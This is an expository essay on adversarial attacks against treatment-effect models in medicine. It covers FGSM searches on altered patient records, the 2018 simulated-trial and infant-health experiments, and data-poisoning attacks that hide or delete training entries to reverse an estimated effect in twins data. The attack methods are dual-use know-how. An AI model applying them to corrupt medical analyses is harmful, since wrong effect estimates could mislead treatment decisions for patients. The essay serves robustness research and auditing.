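Here d is the number of features and γ is the smoothness of the true effect, roughly the number of times it can be differentiated. The two rates differ only by a power of log n. With four features, γ = 2 and 10,000 patients, the formulas give 0.01 for the average and 0.03 for the worst case, before multiplying by constants that the theorem leaves unspecified. When the propensity score and untreated outcome are rougher, both errors shrink more slowly, but the worst-case rate is still larger only by a logarithmic factor.

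This is encouraging, because a small worst-case error would rule out the sudden drop in Papangelou and colleagues' example. If every estimate is within e of the truth, two estimates can't differ by more than 2e plus the difference between the true effects. For example, if e is 0.05 and two patients have the same true effect, their estimates can differ by at most 0.1.

But the guarantee applies to a specially built version of the R-learner, under conditions on how features are distributed and how well the method estimates the propensity score and untreated outcome. It doesn't carry over to a neural network with a low PEHE. The error also shrinks slowly as patients are added when there are many features. With 25 features and γ = 2, a hundred times as many patients would cut the average squared error by only about half.

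Work on ordinary regression, which predicts one outcome, helps explain why a flexible network can be accurate on average but inaccurate in places. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, found the lowest worst-case error any method can achieve when an adversary may move each input slightly. This error is the error without an adversary plus a term that grows with the size of the permitted change. Below a certain size, the change doesn't affect the rate at which the error shrinks with more data.

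That result is for the best method. A follow-up by Peng and Yang (2026), *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, showed that models which fit their training data exactly can't match that result, even though they can match the best possible average error. Suppose 80% of treated patients of a certain kind recover, but one in the training data died. A model that fits the data exactly must predict a zero chance of recovery for that patient's record. If the dip in predictions around that record is narrow enough, average accuracy hardly falls, but a small change to a similar record can produce a very wrong prediction. Adding patients to the training data can make this worse by adding dips, an effect that Peng and Yang call the "curse of sample size".

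Peng and Yang did not study treatment effects, but a T-learner that fits both groups exactly would have the same weakness. The treated model's prediction would dip near the patient who died, and nothing would make the untreated model's prediction dip there too, so the estimated effect could fall by as much as 0.8 near that patient. In Peng and Yang's theory, the weakness appears only when a model fits closely enough to reproduce the random noise in individual outcomes, so models that fit more loosely avoid it.

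### Could 0.6 and 0.4 be correct?

The example assumes that the true effect for the second patient is y1 − y0 = 1. This is questionable, because outcomes usually depend partly on things that no record contains. Suppose 60% of patients with the second patient's features do well with treatment and 40% do well without it. The true effect at x′ is then 0.2, which is what the model estimates.

If the two outcomes are independent, 36 of every 100 patients like the second one do well only with treatment, 16 do well only without it, and 48 have the same outcome either way. The average effect is 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20. The second patient could be one of the 36. A perfect model's estimate would differ from y1 − y0 by 0.8 for each of these 36 people.

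The choice of target therefore changes what counts as a good model. Shalit and colleagues define PEHE using the average outcomes of patients with the same features, so a model that predicts 0.6 and 0.4 for this group has a PEHE of 0. If they had used each patient's y1 − y0, the same model would score 0.48. Papangelou and colleagues define the individual treatment effect as an expected difference, but their error formula for a single patient compares the estimate with y1 − y0, which can only be −1, 0 or 1.

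Among other papers, *Individual Treatment Effect* (2025) targets y1 − y0, and *A tutorial on individualized treatment effect prediction from randomized trials* (2021) targets the expected difference. *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (de Paula and Tamer, 2026) allows chance to affect even a single person's outcomes. Each person has a range of possible outcomes under each treatment, and the individual effect is the difference between the two means. Under this definition, 0.6 and 0.4 could be right for the second patient even if the doctor knew everything about her.

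The philosophical disagreement has limited practical importance. De Paula and Tamer show that fixed and chancy outcomes produce the same averages in data that record each person once, as most trials do. In either case, a model can learn only the difference between two probabilities from the features, so that difference is the fairer standard for judging its estimate.

### What the changed estimate should be compared with

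Research on classifiers has faced a similar problem. Diochnos and colleagues found three definitions of an adversarial example in use. One compares the new prediction with the model's original prediction, another with the true label of the original input, and the third with the true label of the changed input. The definitions agree if the original prediction was correct and the change to the input does not change the true label. The second condition usually holds for photographs. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) argues that a change should not count as adversarial if it alters the true label.

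For treatment effects, the right comparison depends on how the record changed. If a nurse mistypes a blood pressure, the patient's actual blood pressure and true effect, τ(x), stay the same. If τ(x) is 0.7, an estimate of 0.2 is wrong for that patient, even if it is right for people who really have the mistyped value. But a perfect model would make the same mistake because it can only use the record it receives, so the remedy is better data entry.

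If x′ is a real patient with unusual features, the estimate should be compared with τ(x′). Papangelou and colleagues are mostly concerned with such patients, and less with deliberate attacks. This case is also the hardest to check. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes that researchers usually can't measure this kind of error even for ordinary classifiers, because the changed inputs have no labels.

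### When the true effect should stay nearly constant

The drop from 0.7 to 0.2 is evidence of a mistake only if the true effect changes by much less. If the true effect changes by at most 0.02, at least one of the two estimates must be off by 0.24 or more. But if it could change by 0.5, both estimates might be correct.

Measurement error can justify the assumption that patients with similar readings have similar average treatment effects. Suppose that repeated blood pressure readings from the same person typically vary by 8 points. Patients recorded at 139 and 141 will then have almost the same mix of underlying blood pressures, so the average effect of a drug should be almost the same in both groups. This is true even if the drug only works when the underlying pressure is above 140. The argument fails if the reading itself changes the treatment, for example because doctors give a higher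 dose to anyone recorded above 140.

The assumption is also reasonable if the changed feature is known to have little influence on how much the treatment helps. In a simulated trial, researchers can check this using the formula that generated the outcomes. In one that Papangelou and colleagues used, treatment adds 2 to the log-odds of a good outcome for patients in a particular subgroup. A member of the subgroup with average features has a 27% chance of a good outcome without treatment and a 73% chance with it, a true effect of 0.46. Raising a purely prognostic feature by one standard deviation lowers the true effect only to 0.44. If a model's estimate fell by 0.5 in response, nearly all of that fall would be the model's error.

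The same simulation shows how the assumption can fail. The subgroup has a sharp border, and patients just outside it get no benefit. A tiny change in a feature that defines the border can therefore reduce the true effect from 0.46 to 0, and a model whose estimate dropped just as suddenly would be correct. Papangelou and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving the predictive features unchanged when they tested whether altered records could mislead a model about who belonged to the subgroup.

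With real patients, researchers can sometimes test the assumption by comparing treated and untreated people on either side of a value such as 140. To detect a difference of 0.5 between the two true effects, they would need about 30 people in each of the four groups, assuming 80% power, a 5% significance level and outcomes close to evenly split. A large trial could include enough people to do this for blood pressure alone, but probably not for a rare combination of 25 features, which might occur in only one patient. Researchers would then have to rely on medical knowledge about which features change the response to the treatment.

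## Finding the small change that moves the estimate most

The patient with predictions of 0.6 and 0.4 was imaginary. To find such a patient for a real model, a researcher chooses a measure of the model's error, then changes the patient's features, within the perturbation limit θ, to maximize it. The choice of measure matters because maximizing the error in one of the two outcome predictions may barely change the difference between them.

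### Four targets

Papangelou and colleagues define four targets. The simplest is the predicted outcome with treatment. Its error is the log-loss J1, which is −ln f̂(x,1) if the patient would do well with treatment and −ln(1 − f̂(x,1)) if not. If the treatment is chemotherapy, maximising J1 finds a nearby record for which the model is most wrong about the outcome with chemotherapy, whatever happens to its prediction for standard care. The predicted outcome without treatment is another target, with a matching loss J0.

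A joint target combines the two losses:

w·J1 + (1 − w)·J0

The weight w is between 0 and 1. Papangelou and colleagues suggest that it could reflect how serious each mistake is, so an auditor who worried mainly about errors in the untreated prediction would choose a low w.

The remaining target is the estimated effect, with the loss

((y1 − y0) − τ̂(x))²

This is one patient's contribution to PEHE. The search keeps y1 and y0 at the original patient's values, so only τ̂(x) varies with the features. Differentiating the square gives 2(τ̂(x) − (y1 − y0)) times the gradient of τ̂(x), which is the difference between the gradients of the two predictions. The factor of 2 doesn't affect the direction, so the search follows

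(τ̂(x) − (y1 − y0)) · (∇f̂(x,1) − ∇f̂(x,0))

The right-hand bracket is the direction that raises the estimated effect fastest. The left-hand bracket is the current error, and its sign determines whether the search moves in that direction or the opposite one.

If the patient would do well only with treatment, y1 − y0 is 1. The estimate can't be higher than 1, so the error is negative and the search lowers the estimate. If the patient would do well only without treatment, the search raises the estimate. If the outcome would be the same either way, the error is τ̂(x) itself, so the search moves the estimate further from zero, raising an estimate of +0.10 and lowering one of −0.10.

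This rule fails when the true effect and the model's estimate are both exactly zero. The gradient is then zero and the search can't start, even if a slightly different record would get a large estimate. Starting from a randomly nudged record solves this. The rule can also choose the direction that produces the smaller error when the model is strongly curved. For example, an estimate of +0.05 might rise to at most 0.10 but fall as far as −0.30. Papangelou and colleagues point out that a region can contain one record that raises the estimate most and another that lowers it most, so searching in both directions and keeping the larger error is safer.

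When a patient's outcome depends on treatment, the joint target and the effect target lead to changes in similar directions. If the patient does well only with treatment, both targets push the treated prediction down and the untreated one up. With predictions of 0.9 and 0.2 and w = 0.5, the joint target gives the two gradients weights of 0.56 and 0.63, while the effect target weights them equally. The two targets differ much more when treatment doesn't change the outcome. If both outcomes are good, the joint target pushes both predictions down, and lowering them equally leaves the estimated effect unchanged.

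None of these losses requires the predicted outcomes to stay correct. When treatment matters, a search on the effect pushes both predictions towards 0.5, and past it if θ is large enough. An auditor looking only for effect errors that occur while the predicted outcomes are correct would need to reject any step that changes a predicted outcome.

Measuring the error against y1 − y0 instead of the average effect τ(x) can reverse the direction of the search. Suppose the treatment raises the chance of recovery by 0.2 among patients like this one, the model estimates 0.3, and this patient would recover only with treatment, so y1 − y0 = 1. The estimate is 0.7 below y1 − y0, so the search lowers it to increase the error, which at first moves it closer to the correct average. If the search used τ(x) instead, it would raise the estimate, which is already 0.1 too high. In a simulation, researchers can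 avoid this problem by calculating τ(x) from the formula that generated the outcomes and measuring the error against it.

### The gradient sign method

Papangelou and colleagues search with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues developed for image classifiers. If L is the loss, the method changes the record in one step:

x′ = x + θ · sign(∇L(x))

The method raises every feature with a positive gradient by θ and lowers every feature with a negative gradient by θ. It treats the loss as a linear function of the features near x, so each feature contributes separately, and moving each one as far as the limit allows produces the largest total increase. A feature with a weak influence moves as far as one with a strong influence because θ limits each feature separately.

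Suppose a patient would recover with or without treatment, and a model with two features predicts 0.80 with treatment and 0.70 without. The gradient of the treated prediction is (0.2, −0.1), the gradient of the untreated prediction is (−0.1, 0.1), and θ is 0.3.

The estimated effect is 0.10 and the true effect is 0, so the error is 0.10. The difference between the gradients is (0.3, −0.2). Multiplying this difference by the error gives (0.03, −0.02). The first component is positive and the second is negative, so the method adds 0.3 to the first feature and subtracts 0.3 from the second. The treated prediction rises by 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.09, to 0.89. The untreated prediction falls by 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.06, to 0.64. The estimated effect is now 0.25, and the model still correctly predicts recovery both with and without treatment.

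Applying the same step to each of the four targets gives:

| Target | Change to the two features | With treatment | Without | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original record) | none | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Treated prediction | −0.3, +0.3 | 0.71 | 0.76 | −0.05 |
| Untreated prediction | +0.3, −0.3 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| Joint loss, w = 0.5 | −0.3, −0.3 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.07 |
| Estimated effect | +0.3, −0.3 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.25 |

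In all five rows, the model predicts recovery with and without treatment. The joint search barely changes the estimated effect, because the two losses pull the first feature in opposite directions. The search on the treated prediction makes a useless treatment look slightly harmful. The search on the untreated prediction finds the same record as the search on the effect here, but the two won't always find the same one.

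These figures assume that the gradients stay constant, but in a neural network they change as the record changes. The iterated form of FGSM therefore takes several smaller steps of size α and recalculates the gradient each time:

x(k+1) = clip(x(k) + α · sign(∇L(x(k))))

If a feature has moved more than θ from its original value, the "clip" operation moves it back to that limit. Lecture notes from the University of Pennsylvania show the whole procedure in fewer than ten lines of code. Papangelou and colleagues used this iterated form in their experiments.

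Stronger searches can find many errors that the sign method misses. Liu (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems*, tried six methods on a classifier that uses survey answers to predict whether someone will die within four years. Averaged over seven perturbation limits, single-step FGSM changed 33% of the predictions that had been correct, an iterated version changed 45%, and AutoAttack, which combines four attacks, changed 65%. AutoAttack took about 47 seconds per attack, compared with 0.06 seconds for FGSM. Papangelou and colleagues call their choice of method illustrative, so a stronger search might well have produced larger errors in their models.

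Random noise is a much weaker test than searching for the worst change. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) describes an audit of models that recommend sepsis treatment. The audit adds random noise to creatinine, a measure of kidney function, while holding all the blood-flow measurements constant, and records how much the recommendation changes. In the two-feature example, moving each feature up or down by 0.3 at random would find the worst change one time in four. With 25 features, the chance would be about one in 34 million. If all 25 had equal influence, the worst change would be five times as large as a typical random one.

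FGSM needs the model's gradient, which a developer or auditor can calculate but an outsider usually can't. An outsider can instead query the model many times, train a copy on its outputs, and use the copy's gradient. Liu describes an experiment by Papernot and colleagues in which more than 84% of the inputs made this way also fooled the original model. For causal forests, which have no useful gradient, a search can try different values and keep those that move the estimate most. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review of 53 papers, lists 61 attacks on models that use tabular data, 23 of which work without gradients.

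### The outcome nobody observed

Three of the four targets can require an outcome that the hospital doesn't have. If a patient got the treatment and recovered, the record contains y1, which is enough to search on J1. Searching on J0, the joint loss or the effect requires y0, which the record doesn't contain. Papangelou and colleagues conclude that only the search on the observed outcome is reliable in practice.

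The missing outcome can determine whether the search raises or lowers the estimate. Suppose the patient in the numerical example was treated and recovered. If she would also have recovered untreated, the true effect is 0 and the search raises the estimate from 0.10 to 0.25. If she would not have recovered untreated, the true effect is 1 and the error is −0.90. The sign of every change then reverses, so a step of the same size lowers the estimate to −0.05. The hospital's file is identical in both cases. The direction would be clear only if the original estimate were negative, because the search would then lower it in either case.

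Papangelou and colleagues estimate the missing outcome from a nearest neighbour. For a treated patient, they find the most similar untreated patient and use that person's observed outcome as y0. For an untreated patient, they take y1 from the most similar treated patient. They can then calculate the effect loss and run the search as before.

A neighbour who closely matches the treated patient can still supply the wrong untreated outcome. Suppose 40% of patients with exactly her recorded features recover without treatment. If patients' outcomes are independent, her untreated outcome and her neighbour's differ with probability 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, so the neighbour's outcome predicts hers little better than a coin toss. Averaging over 25 neighbours would estimate the 40% with a standard error of about 10 points, but some of those neighbours would be less similar to her.

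In the simulated trials that Papangelou and colleagues used, at most five of the 15 features affect the outcome, so a substitute neighbour chosen for being close on all 15 could be quite different on the ones that matter. Shalit and colleagues had used the same substitute to choose settings for their networks. Mistakes about individual patients can partly cancel across a whole dataset in that use, but not when each patient has a separate search. Papangelou and colleagues leave open how much the substitute affects the quality of the records they find.

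Another way around the problem is to compare the new estimate with the model's earlier estimate. This comparison requires neither potential outcome. Sun, He and colleagues (2023) use it in *Robustness-enhanced Uplift Modeling with Adversarial Feature Desensitization* for marketing models, which estimate how much an incentive such as a coupon would change a customer's behaviour. They search for the altered record whose estimated effect differs most from the original estimate. The search follows the gradient, scaled to a fixed length, whereas FGSM uses only the gradient's signs. It changes only the features that another part of the model has selected as important.

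This method finds unstable estimates, but it doesn't show which are wrong. If the original estimate was far too high, the search might lower it to the correct value and report that as the worst change.

### Which altered records are plausible

A search can also produce a record that no patient could have. Setting a limit on the size of the change is also difficult, because a record mixes grams, years and yes-or-no answers.

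A limit of θ = 0.3 has no clear meaning until the features share a scale, so researchers often divide each feature by its standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 500 g for birth weight and 20 mmHg for blood pressure, the limit allows changes of 150 g and 6 mmHg. A hospital scale is accurate to well within 150 g, but repeated blood pressure readings can differ by more than 6 mmHg. The same θ can therefore be too generous for birth weight and too strict for blood pressure. If the limit is meant to reflect measurement error, each feature needs its own, based on how accurately staff can measure it.

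A gradient step might produce values that need rounding, such as 23.4 years for a mother's age or 0.3 for a "no" coded as 0. Rounding the age to 23 may undo part of the error, so the researcher has to run the model again on the rounded record. A yes-or-no feature can only switch from one answer to the other. With 19 such features, a computer could try all 524,288 combinations, though most of them would describe a very different patient.

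Liu wrote 247 rules that use medical knowledge to exclude other records. Some set ranges, such as a maximum systolic blood pressure of 140 for people under 60. Others link features, so a record marked "diabetic" must have raised glucose, and a pregnant patient must be female and between 15 and 50. When an altered record breaks a rule, a program moves the offending values back into the permitted range and checks again. If repeating this doesn't fix the record, the program searches for the closest record that satisfies every rule.

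Such rules can be too strict. Many people under 60 have a systolic blood pressure above 140, and they are the most likely to need blood pressure drugs. A search that excluded them could miss the patients for whom an estimated effect matters most. Liu also requires the correlations between features to stay close to their expected values, but a correlation describes a group of records, so a group can have the right correlation between height and weight and still include a few records with impossible combinations of the two.

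Liu reports a 97.6% success rate in generating plausible records, but this rate counts combinations of search method and perturbation limit, not individual records. Of the 42 combinations tested, 41 passed the check on ranges, and 35 preserved the expected correlations before automatic repairs. Liu scaled each feature to run from −1 to 1 and allowed changes of up to 2, its full range. In one example, a 20-year-old's age is changed to 60. At the smallest limit, 0.1, which is 5% of a feature's range, the methods still changed between 18% and 37% of correct predictions. These results are better evidence of a weakness to small changes than the averages over all seven limits.

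In *Ripple Perturbations Through Structure*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026) learn the links between features from data instead of writing them by hand. They fit models of which features depend on which others, so that when the search changes one feature, the method also adjusts those that depend on it. Suppose head circumference tends to rise by 0.3 cm for every extra 100 g of birth weight. If the search adds 100 g to a baby's weight, the method also adds 0.3 cm to the head circumference before considering any separate change to it. The method also keeps the new record from being much less likely than the original under the fitted models. In tests on ordinary classifiers, it beat earlier attacks in 45 of 50 settings.

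If a search on treatment effects passes changes on to linked features, changing a purely prognostic feature might also change a predictive one, which would change the true effect. A researcher who wanted to keep the true effect nearly constant would have to block the links between such features or recalculate the true effect for the new record.

Requiring records to be plausible does not make a model safe. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) reports that limits on the features gave substantial protection against attacks that ignored them, but that attacks designed to respect the limits still succeeded. This research mostly concerns non-medical data. The review of 53 papers classifies 24 as general, 19 as cybersecurity, five as finance and five as other applications, with no medical category. It found that 23 papers examined whether an attack was feasible in practice, but only one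 explicitly examined plausibility.

Which features should stay fixed depends on where the change comes from. An attacker who intercepts a glucose monitor can alter its readings but not the patient's age. In the attacks described in *ROAST* (2026), the attacker also reads the patient's other data and can therefore keep a false heart rate consistent with blood pressure. A clerk making a typing error could change any field, including sex or date of birth. If the altered record stands for a different patient, almost any feature may differ, as long as such a patient could exist. Papangelou and colleagues could therefore reasonably change a mother's age in their experiment, even though a particular mother's age is fixed.

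### The 2018 simulated trial

Papangelou and colleagues first tested their searches on simulated trials, where they knew both potential outcomes. Each trial had 2,000 patients, each with 15 features drawn independently from a normal distribution. They used half the patients to train the network, a quarter to choose its settings and a quarter to test it. They repeated the simulation 100 times with new outcomes.

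The formula for the log-odds of a good outcome was

−1 + 0.5·X1 + 0.5·X2 − 0.5·X7 + 0.5·X2·X7 + 2·T·(1 if the patient is in subgroup S, otherwise 0)

The treatment therefore helps only patients in S, meaning those with one feature below 0.545 and another above −0.545. About 71% of patients meet each condition, so about half meet both.

The paper numbers its 15 features from 1 but defines the subgroup using X0 and X1, then describes X1 and X2 as the predictive features. Perhaps the features were numbered from zero in the code and from one in the text. Anyone repeating the experiment from the paper alone would have to guess which two features define the subgroup.

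They compared three versions of the iterated search. One maximised the loss on the observed outcome, another maximised the effect loss using both true outcomes, and the third used the nearest neighbour's outcome in place of the missing one. Searches on the effect also changed the loss on the observed outcome, and vice versa, but these side effects were small, partly because the changes often left predictions on the same side of 0.5. The results are curves, which show that the targets behave differently but don't give precise sizes.

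This experiment supports the claim that a search can damage an estimated effect without damaging the predicted outcome much. However, Papangelou and colleagues do not report how many patients had two correct predictions and a badly wrong effect. Readers can't work out that number from an average loss, because it combines patients whose predictions crossed 0.5 with those whose predictions did not.

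### Moving patients in and out of a subgroup

Drug developers often want to identify the patients who benefit most, and a model can do this by selecting everyone whose estimated effect is above a threshold δ. In their next experiment, which is closer to a medical decision, Papangelou and colleagues tested whether altered records could make the model select the wrong people.

They used the simulated trial and a variant in which X3 and X4 define the subgroup. The variant is a cleaner test because these two features affect only the response to treatment, while X1, X2 and X7 affect only the patient's general outlook. The search could not change the predictive features, so each altered patient's true subgroup membership stayed the same.

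For each value of δ, the researchers calculated the true positive rate (the share of real members that the model selected) and the false positive rate (the share of non-members that it selected). Plotting the first against the second gives a curve that lies far above the diagonal for a good model and along it for a model that guesses. The altered records moved the curves towards the diagonal, and searches that targeted the effect moved them further than searches that targeted the observed outcome. The network was therefore using features that should not have affected who belonged to the subgroup.

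The true effect can vary even when the predictive features are fixed. For example, it is 46 percentage points for a subgroup member with average features but 22 for one whose untreated log-odds are +1. So some of the change in the estimated effects could be correct. But the true effect is always zero for patients outside the subgroup, so a perfect model with a low threshold would still separate the two groups. The worse separation must therefore come from the model's errors.

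This is the most relevant of the 2018 results because it measures errors in the estimated effect directly and uses changes that should not alter a patient's group. However, its simulated patients have independent features, which makes it easy to change one feature without the others. In a real trial, age and kidney function tend to change together, so a search with the same rule could produce combinations that rarely occur.

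### The infant health data

For a more realistic case, Papangelou and colleagues used data from the Infant Health and Development Program, the randomised trial of specialist home visits behind the IHDP benchmark. The trial measured whether the visits improved children's cognitive test scores. Their version had 985 children and 25 features, six of them continuous and 19 yes-or-no. (The 747-child version that Shalit and colleagues used leaves out a non-random part of the treated group, to imitate data from ordinary practice.)

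As in other versions of IHDP, a formula generated the outcomes, which the researchers reduced to good or bad. They trained a network with two shared layers and two layers for each treatment, using 65% of the children for training, 25% for choosing settings and 10% for testing. They averaged the results over 1,000 simulated sets of outcomes, which reduces the influence of chance in the outcomes but adds no new families.

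The search could alter only birth weight, head circumference and the mother's age, and it rounded each to a possible value. These limits made the altered records easy to read, but capping and rounding each feature separately doesn't ensure that the combination is plausible. For example, the search could increase a baby's birth weight while reducing its head circumference.

In one published example, a child would have a bad outcome with home visits, but the model predicted a good one after slight changes to two of her features. A small edit can therefore make the predicted outcome under treatment wrong. This differs from the hidden error in the opening example, because an ordinary accuracy check could have caught the mistake if the child had received the visits.

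Even calling this a mistake requires assuming that the altered child would have the same outcome as the original. The researchers divided a continuous score into good and bad outcomes, so a slightly higher birth weight might really move a child from just below the dividing line to above it. They could test this by putting the altered features through the formula that generated the scores.

*Adapting Neural Networks for the Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Shi et al., 2019), which introduced DragonNet, calls the dataset the standard test for such networks but says that its small size and limited simulations make it hard to draw conclusions. Although a test set of about 98 children can provide clear examples of failure, it can't show how common such failures would be in a hospital.

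### What others have repeated

No published study appears to have repeated the 2018 experiments directly. Papangelou returned to the stability of subgroups in a 2021 thesis, but measured it by flipping the labels of 10% of the data and seeing how the selected subgroup changed. That tests sensitivity to the training data, whereas the adversarial-patient experiments kept the trained model fixed and changed its input records.

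The work by Sun and colleagues is the closest successor because its search targets the estimated effect. Before building that search, they ran a simpler test on data from a Chinese short-video platform that had randomly shown users high- or low-clarity videos for a week. The data covered more than 3.6 million users and 123 features. They added small amounts of random noise to 30% of the continuous features and trained the same S-learner on each noisy copy.

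They then divided users into five groups by estimated effect. In a good model, the group with the highest estimates should benefit most, and the benefit should fall steadily from group to group. Noise in some features upset this order and even reversed the trend. This supports the idea that small changes in a few features can spoil effect estimates, but the models had also been retrained on the noisy data, so the result doesn't separate the effect of noisy inputs from the effect of retraining.

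Sun and colleagues used their adversarial search to create training examples, then tested the resulting model on the video data and the 747-child version of the infant data. Their scores measure how well the model ranks people by benefit, not how far the search could move one person's estimate or whether the predicted outcomes stayed correct when the estimate moved.

Of the 61 attacks on tabular data in the 2025 review, 58 target classification. One of the exceptions, by Kong and Ge, adapts the iterated sign method to models that predict a number, by maximising the change in the output within a fixed limit. The same idea would work for an estimated treatment effect without knowledge of y1 or y0, but Kong and Ge were not studying treatment effects.

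Some newer medical work focuses on choosing a treatment rather than estimating its effect. *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty* (2026) describes a method for a doctor treating a new patient whose features might vary within a set region. The treatment with the best predicted outcome at the recorded values may do badly elsewhere in the region, so the method favours one that does reasonably well throughout it. The danger is similar, but the paper doesn't test whether the networks from 2018 would fail in the same way on new data.

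The most useful replication would take a model fitted to a real trial, limit the change in each feature to its measurement error, and count the patients whose predicted outcomes with and without treatment both stay the same while the estimated effect changes by, say, 20 points. This count can be made without knowing counterfactual outcomes. The replication could also include causal forests and newer pretrained models, since few tests have deliberately searched for small changes that alter their individual effect estimates.

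## Changing the training or trial data instead of the patient's record

The searches described so far change one patient's record and leave the model unchanged. Someone who controls the training or trial data can create the same mismatch, good predictions with a wrong estimate of the treatment effect, before the model is used on any patient.

Most studies of this kind measure how far the average treatment effect (ATE) moves, which gives only limited information about individual effects. Many methods calculate the ATE by averaging τ̂(x) over all patients. If tampering raises that average by 12 points, at least one patient's estimate has risen by 12 or more, but the average doesn't show whose. The average can also stay the same while individual estimates change, for example if tampering raises half of them by 20 points and lowers the other half by 20. Some methods calculate the ATE without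 averaging individual estimates, so a shift in their ATE need not mean that any individual estimate has moved.

### Hiding values without changing any

*Exploiting Missing Data Remediation Strategies Using Adversarial Missingness Attacks* (Koyuncu, Gittens and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who supplies the training data and can only delete entries. Every remaining value is genuine, so checking digital signatures would find nothing wrong. Deleting a value also can't create an impossible patient, which was a constant problem for searches that edit records.

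In an invented example, 60 of 100 patients with high blood pressure recover, and 40 of 100 with normal blood pressure do. The attacker deletes the readings of 20 patients with high pressure who recovered and 20 with normal pressure who didn't. If the analyst drops incomplete records, as many do, 40 of the 80 patients left in each group recovered, and blood pressure appears unrelated to recovery.

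Real tables have many columns, and analysts often fill the gaps instead, for example with the column's average (mean imputation). A table with N rows and d columns allows 2^(N×d) choices of what to hide, far too many to try. Koyuncu and colleagues therefore look for a rule p that gives each entry a probability of being hidden. They find it by solving one optimisation problem inside another:

minimise over p: g(θ̃) + λ × (share of entries hidden), where θ̃ minimises f̃(θ, p)

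The inner problem is to predict which model θ̃ the analyst will fit after the rule hides entries and the analyst handles the missing data. The outer problem is to adjust the rule so that this model gets closer to the attacker's goal. The function g measures how far the model is from that goal, and λ sets the penalty for hiding entries, since a table with many missing entries would look suspicious. The analyst's real procedure doesn't change smoothly with p, so the attacker uses a smooth approximation to it, f̃, in order to follow gradients. If the analyst drops incomplete records, the approximation makes sense because, in a large dataset, dropping a record with probability 30% is like giving it 70% of its usual weight.

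In one demonstration, a logistic regression sorts points into two classes using two coordinates. The attacker hides one coordinate for 8.4% of the points, and the analyst fills the gaps with the mean. Accuracy falls by about 0.4%, but the coefficient on that coordinate, which does predict the class, drops to nearly zero (p = 0.688).

*Exploiting the Data Gap* (Koyuncu, Gittens and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, gives results on real data. In a model of wine quality, hiding 5.5% of the alcohol readings raised the p-value for alcohol from 4 × 10⁻⁴³ to 0.81, while test accuracy only fell from 72.4% to 72.1%. Hiding the same share at random left alcohol highly significant. The attack was harder to conceal in a model of house prices. Making local income look irrelevant required hiding 18% of the income values and raised the test error by about 40%, which an auditor would probably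 notice. The attack is hard to detect only when the model can predict nearly as well without the targeted feature.

### Reversing an average effect in twins

Koyuncu and colleagues then attacked an estimated treatment effect. The Twins dataset contains 11,400 pairs of twins who weighed under 2 kg at birth, with 30 features. The "treatment" is being the heavier twin, and the outcome is death in infancy. Mortality was 16.08% among the heavier twins and 17.69% among the lighter ones, so the true average effect was −1.61 percentage points. To imitate ordinary data, the researchers kept one randomly chosen twin from each pair.

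The attacker wanted the estimate to be +10 percentage points, which would mean that being heavier is dangerous. The attack could hide values of only two features, gestational age and the mother's weight gain during pregnancy, and did not change the treatment column. The attacker designed the rule for hiding values against a simple logistic regression, but it also worked on other methods when the analyst used mean imputation. The table gives the average estimated effect, in percentage points, for different shares of records controlled by the attacker.

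| Method | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% | Random hiding (100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TARNet | 10.5 | 8.5 | 7.3 | 1.6 | −1.0 |
| Two separate networks | 10.4 | 7.4 | 3.7 | −1.5 | −2.6 |
| Linear regression | 9.9 | 10.1 | 6.3 | 2.3 | −1.5 |
| Causal forest | 7.7 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 1.5 | −1.4 |

The attacker hid only 7.2% of the values in the two columns when controlling all the records, and 11.1%, 24.3% and 12.5% when controlling 75%, 50% and 25% of them. These percentages are of the whole dataset, so an attacker with half the records hid almost half of the relevant values in them. A hospital that submitted a file with so many missing values would attract questions. Koyuncu and colleagues describe the attack as consistently successful under reduced access, but with 25% control the two separate networks still estimated −1.5, close to the true value.

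The attack probably works by hiding how ill some of the babies were. If the attacker removes the records of very short pregnancies mainly among the heavier twins, filling in the missing values with the average makes those twins look less premature than they were. The model then underestimates their risk from prematurity and attributes the extra deaths to being heavier. Because chance decided which twin of each pair stayed in the data, an analyst could have caught this by comparing the two groups' death rates, which the attack doesn't change. In ordinary hospital data, confounding would make that comparison misleading.

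TARNet, the two networks and the linear regression calculate the ATE by averaging individual estimates, so when the attacker controlled everything, those estimates were on average 11 to 13 points higher than with random hiding. The experiment doesn't show how the error was spread between babies, or whether predictions of death stayed accurate. There is separate evidence that missing data can damage estimates for particular kinds of patients without any attacker. *To Impute or Not to Impute?* (Berrevoets, 2023) found that filling every gap can remove information a treatment-effect model needs, while filling none causes bias when treatment affects what goes missing. Its experiments covered conditional effects as well as averages.

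### Removing or adding a few records

Removing whole records can matter as much as changing single entries. In *Stress-Testing Causal Claims via Cardinality Repairs*, Gabbay, Guan and colleagues (2025) searched the same twins data for a small set of records whose removal would change the conclusion. Deleting 270 records, 1.1% of their sample, moved the estimated effect from −1.6 points to −0.09. The deleted records weren't outliers by the usual tests. Many seemed to belong to extremely premature babies.

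Kim (2026), in *Data-Poisoning Audits for Causal Effect Estimation*, examines how far a few plausible extra records could move an estimate. The audit applies to augmented inverse-probability weighting (AIPW), a standard method for estimating average effects. AIPW averages the score ỹ that the DR-learner uses as its training target. For a treated patient, calculating this score involves dividing the prediction error by the estimated chance of treatment.

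This gives a lot of weight to people who received a treatment that is rare for patients like them. If doctors treat only 2% of patients of some kind, each treated patient represents 50 people. Suppose the model predicts an 80% chance of recovery with treatment for one of them, and she doesn't recover. The correction to her score is −0.8/0.02 = −40, enough to lower the average effect among 1,000 patients by 4 percentage points. A trial that treats half its patients at random is much less exposed, because the correction would be −1.6 and the average would fall by less than 0.2 points.

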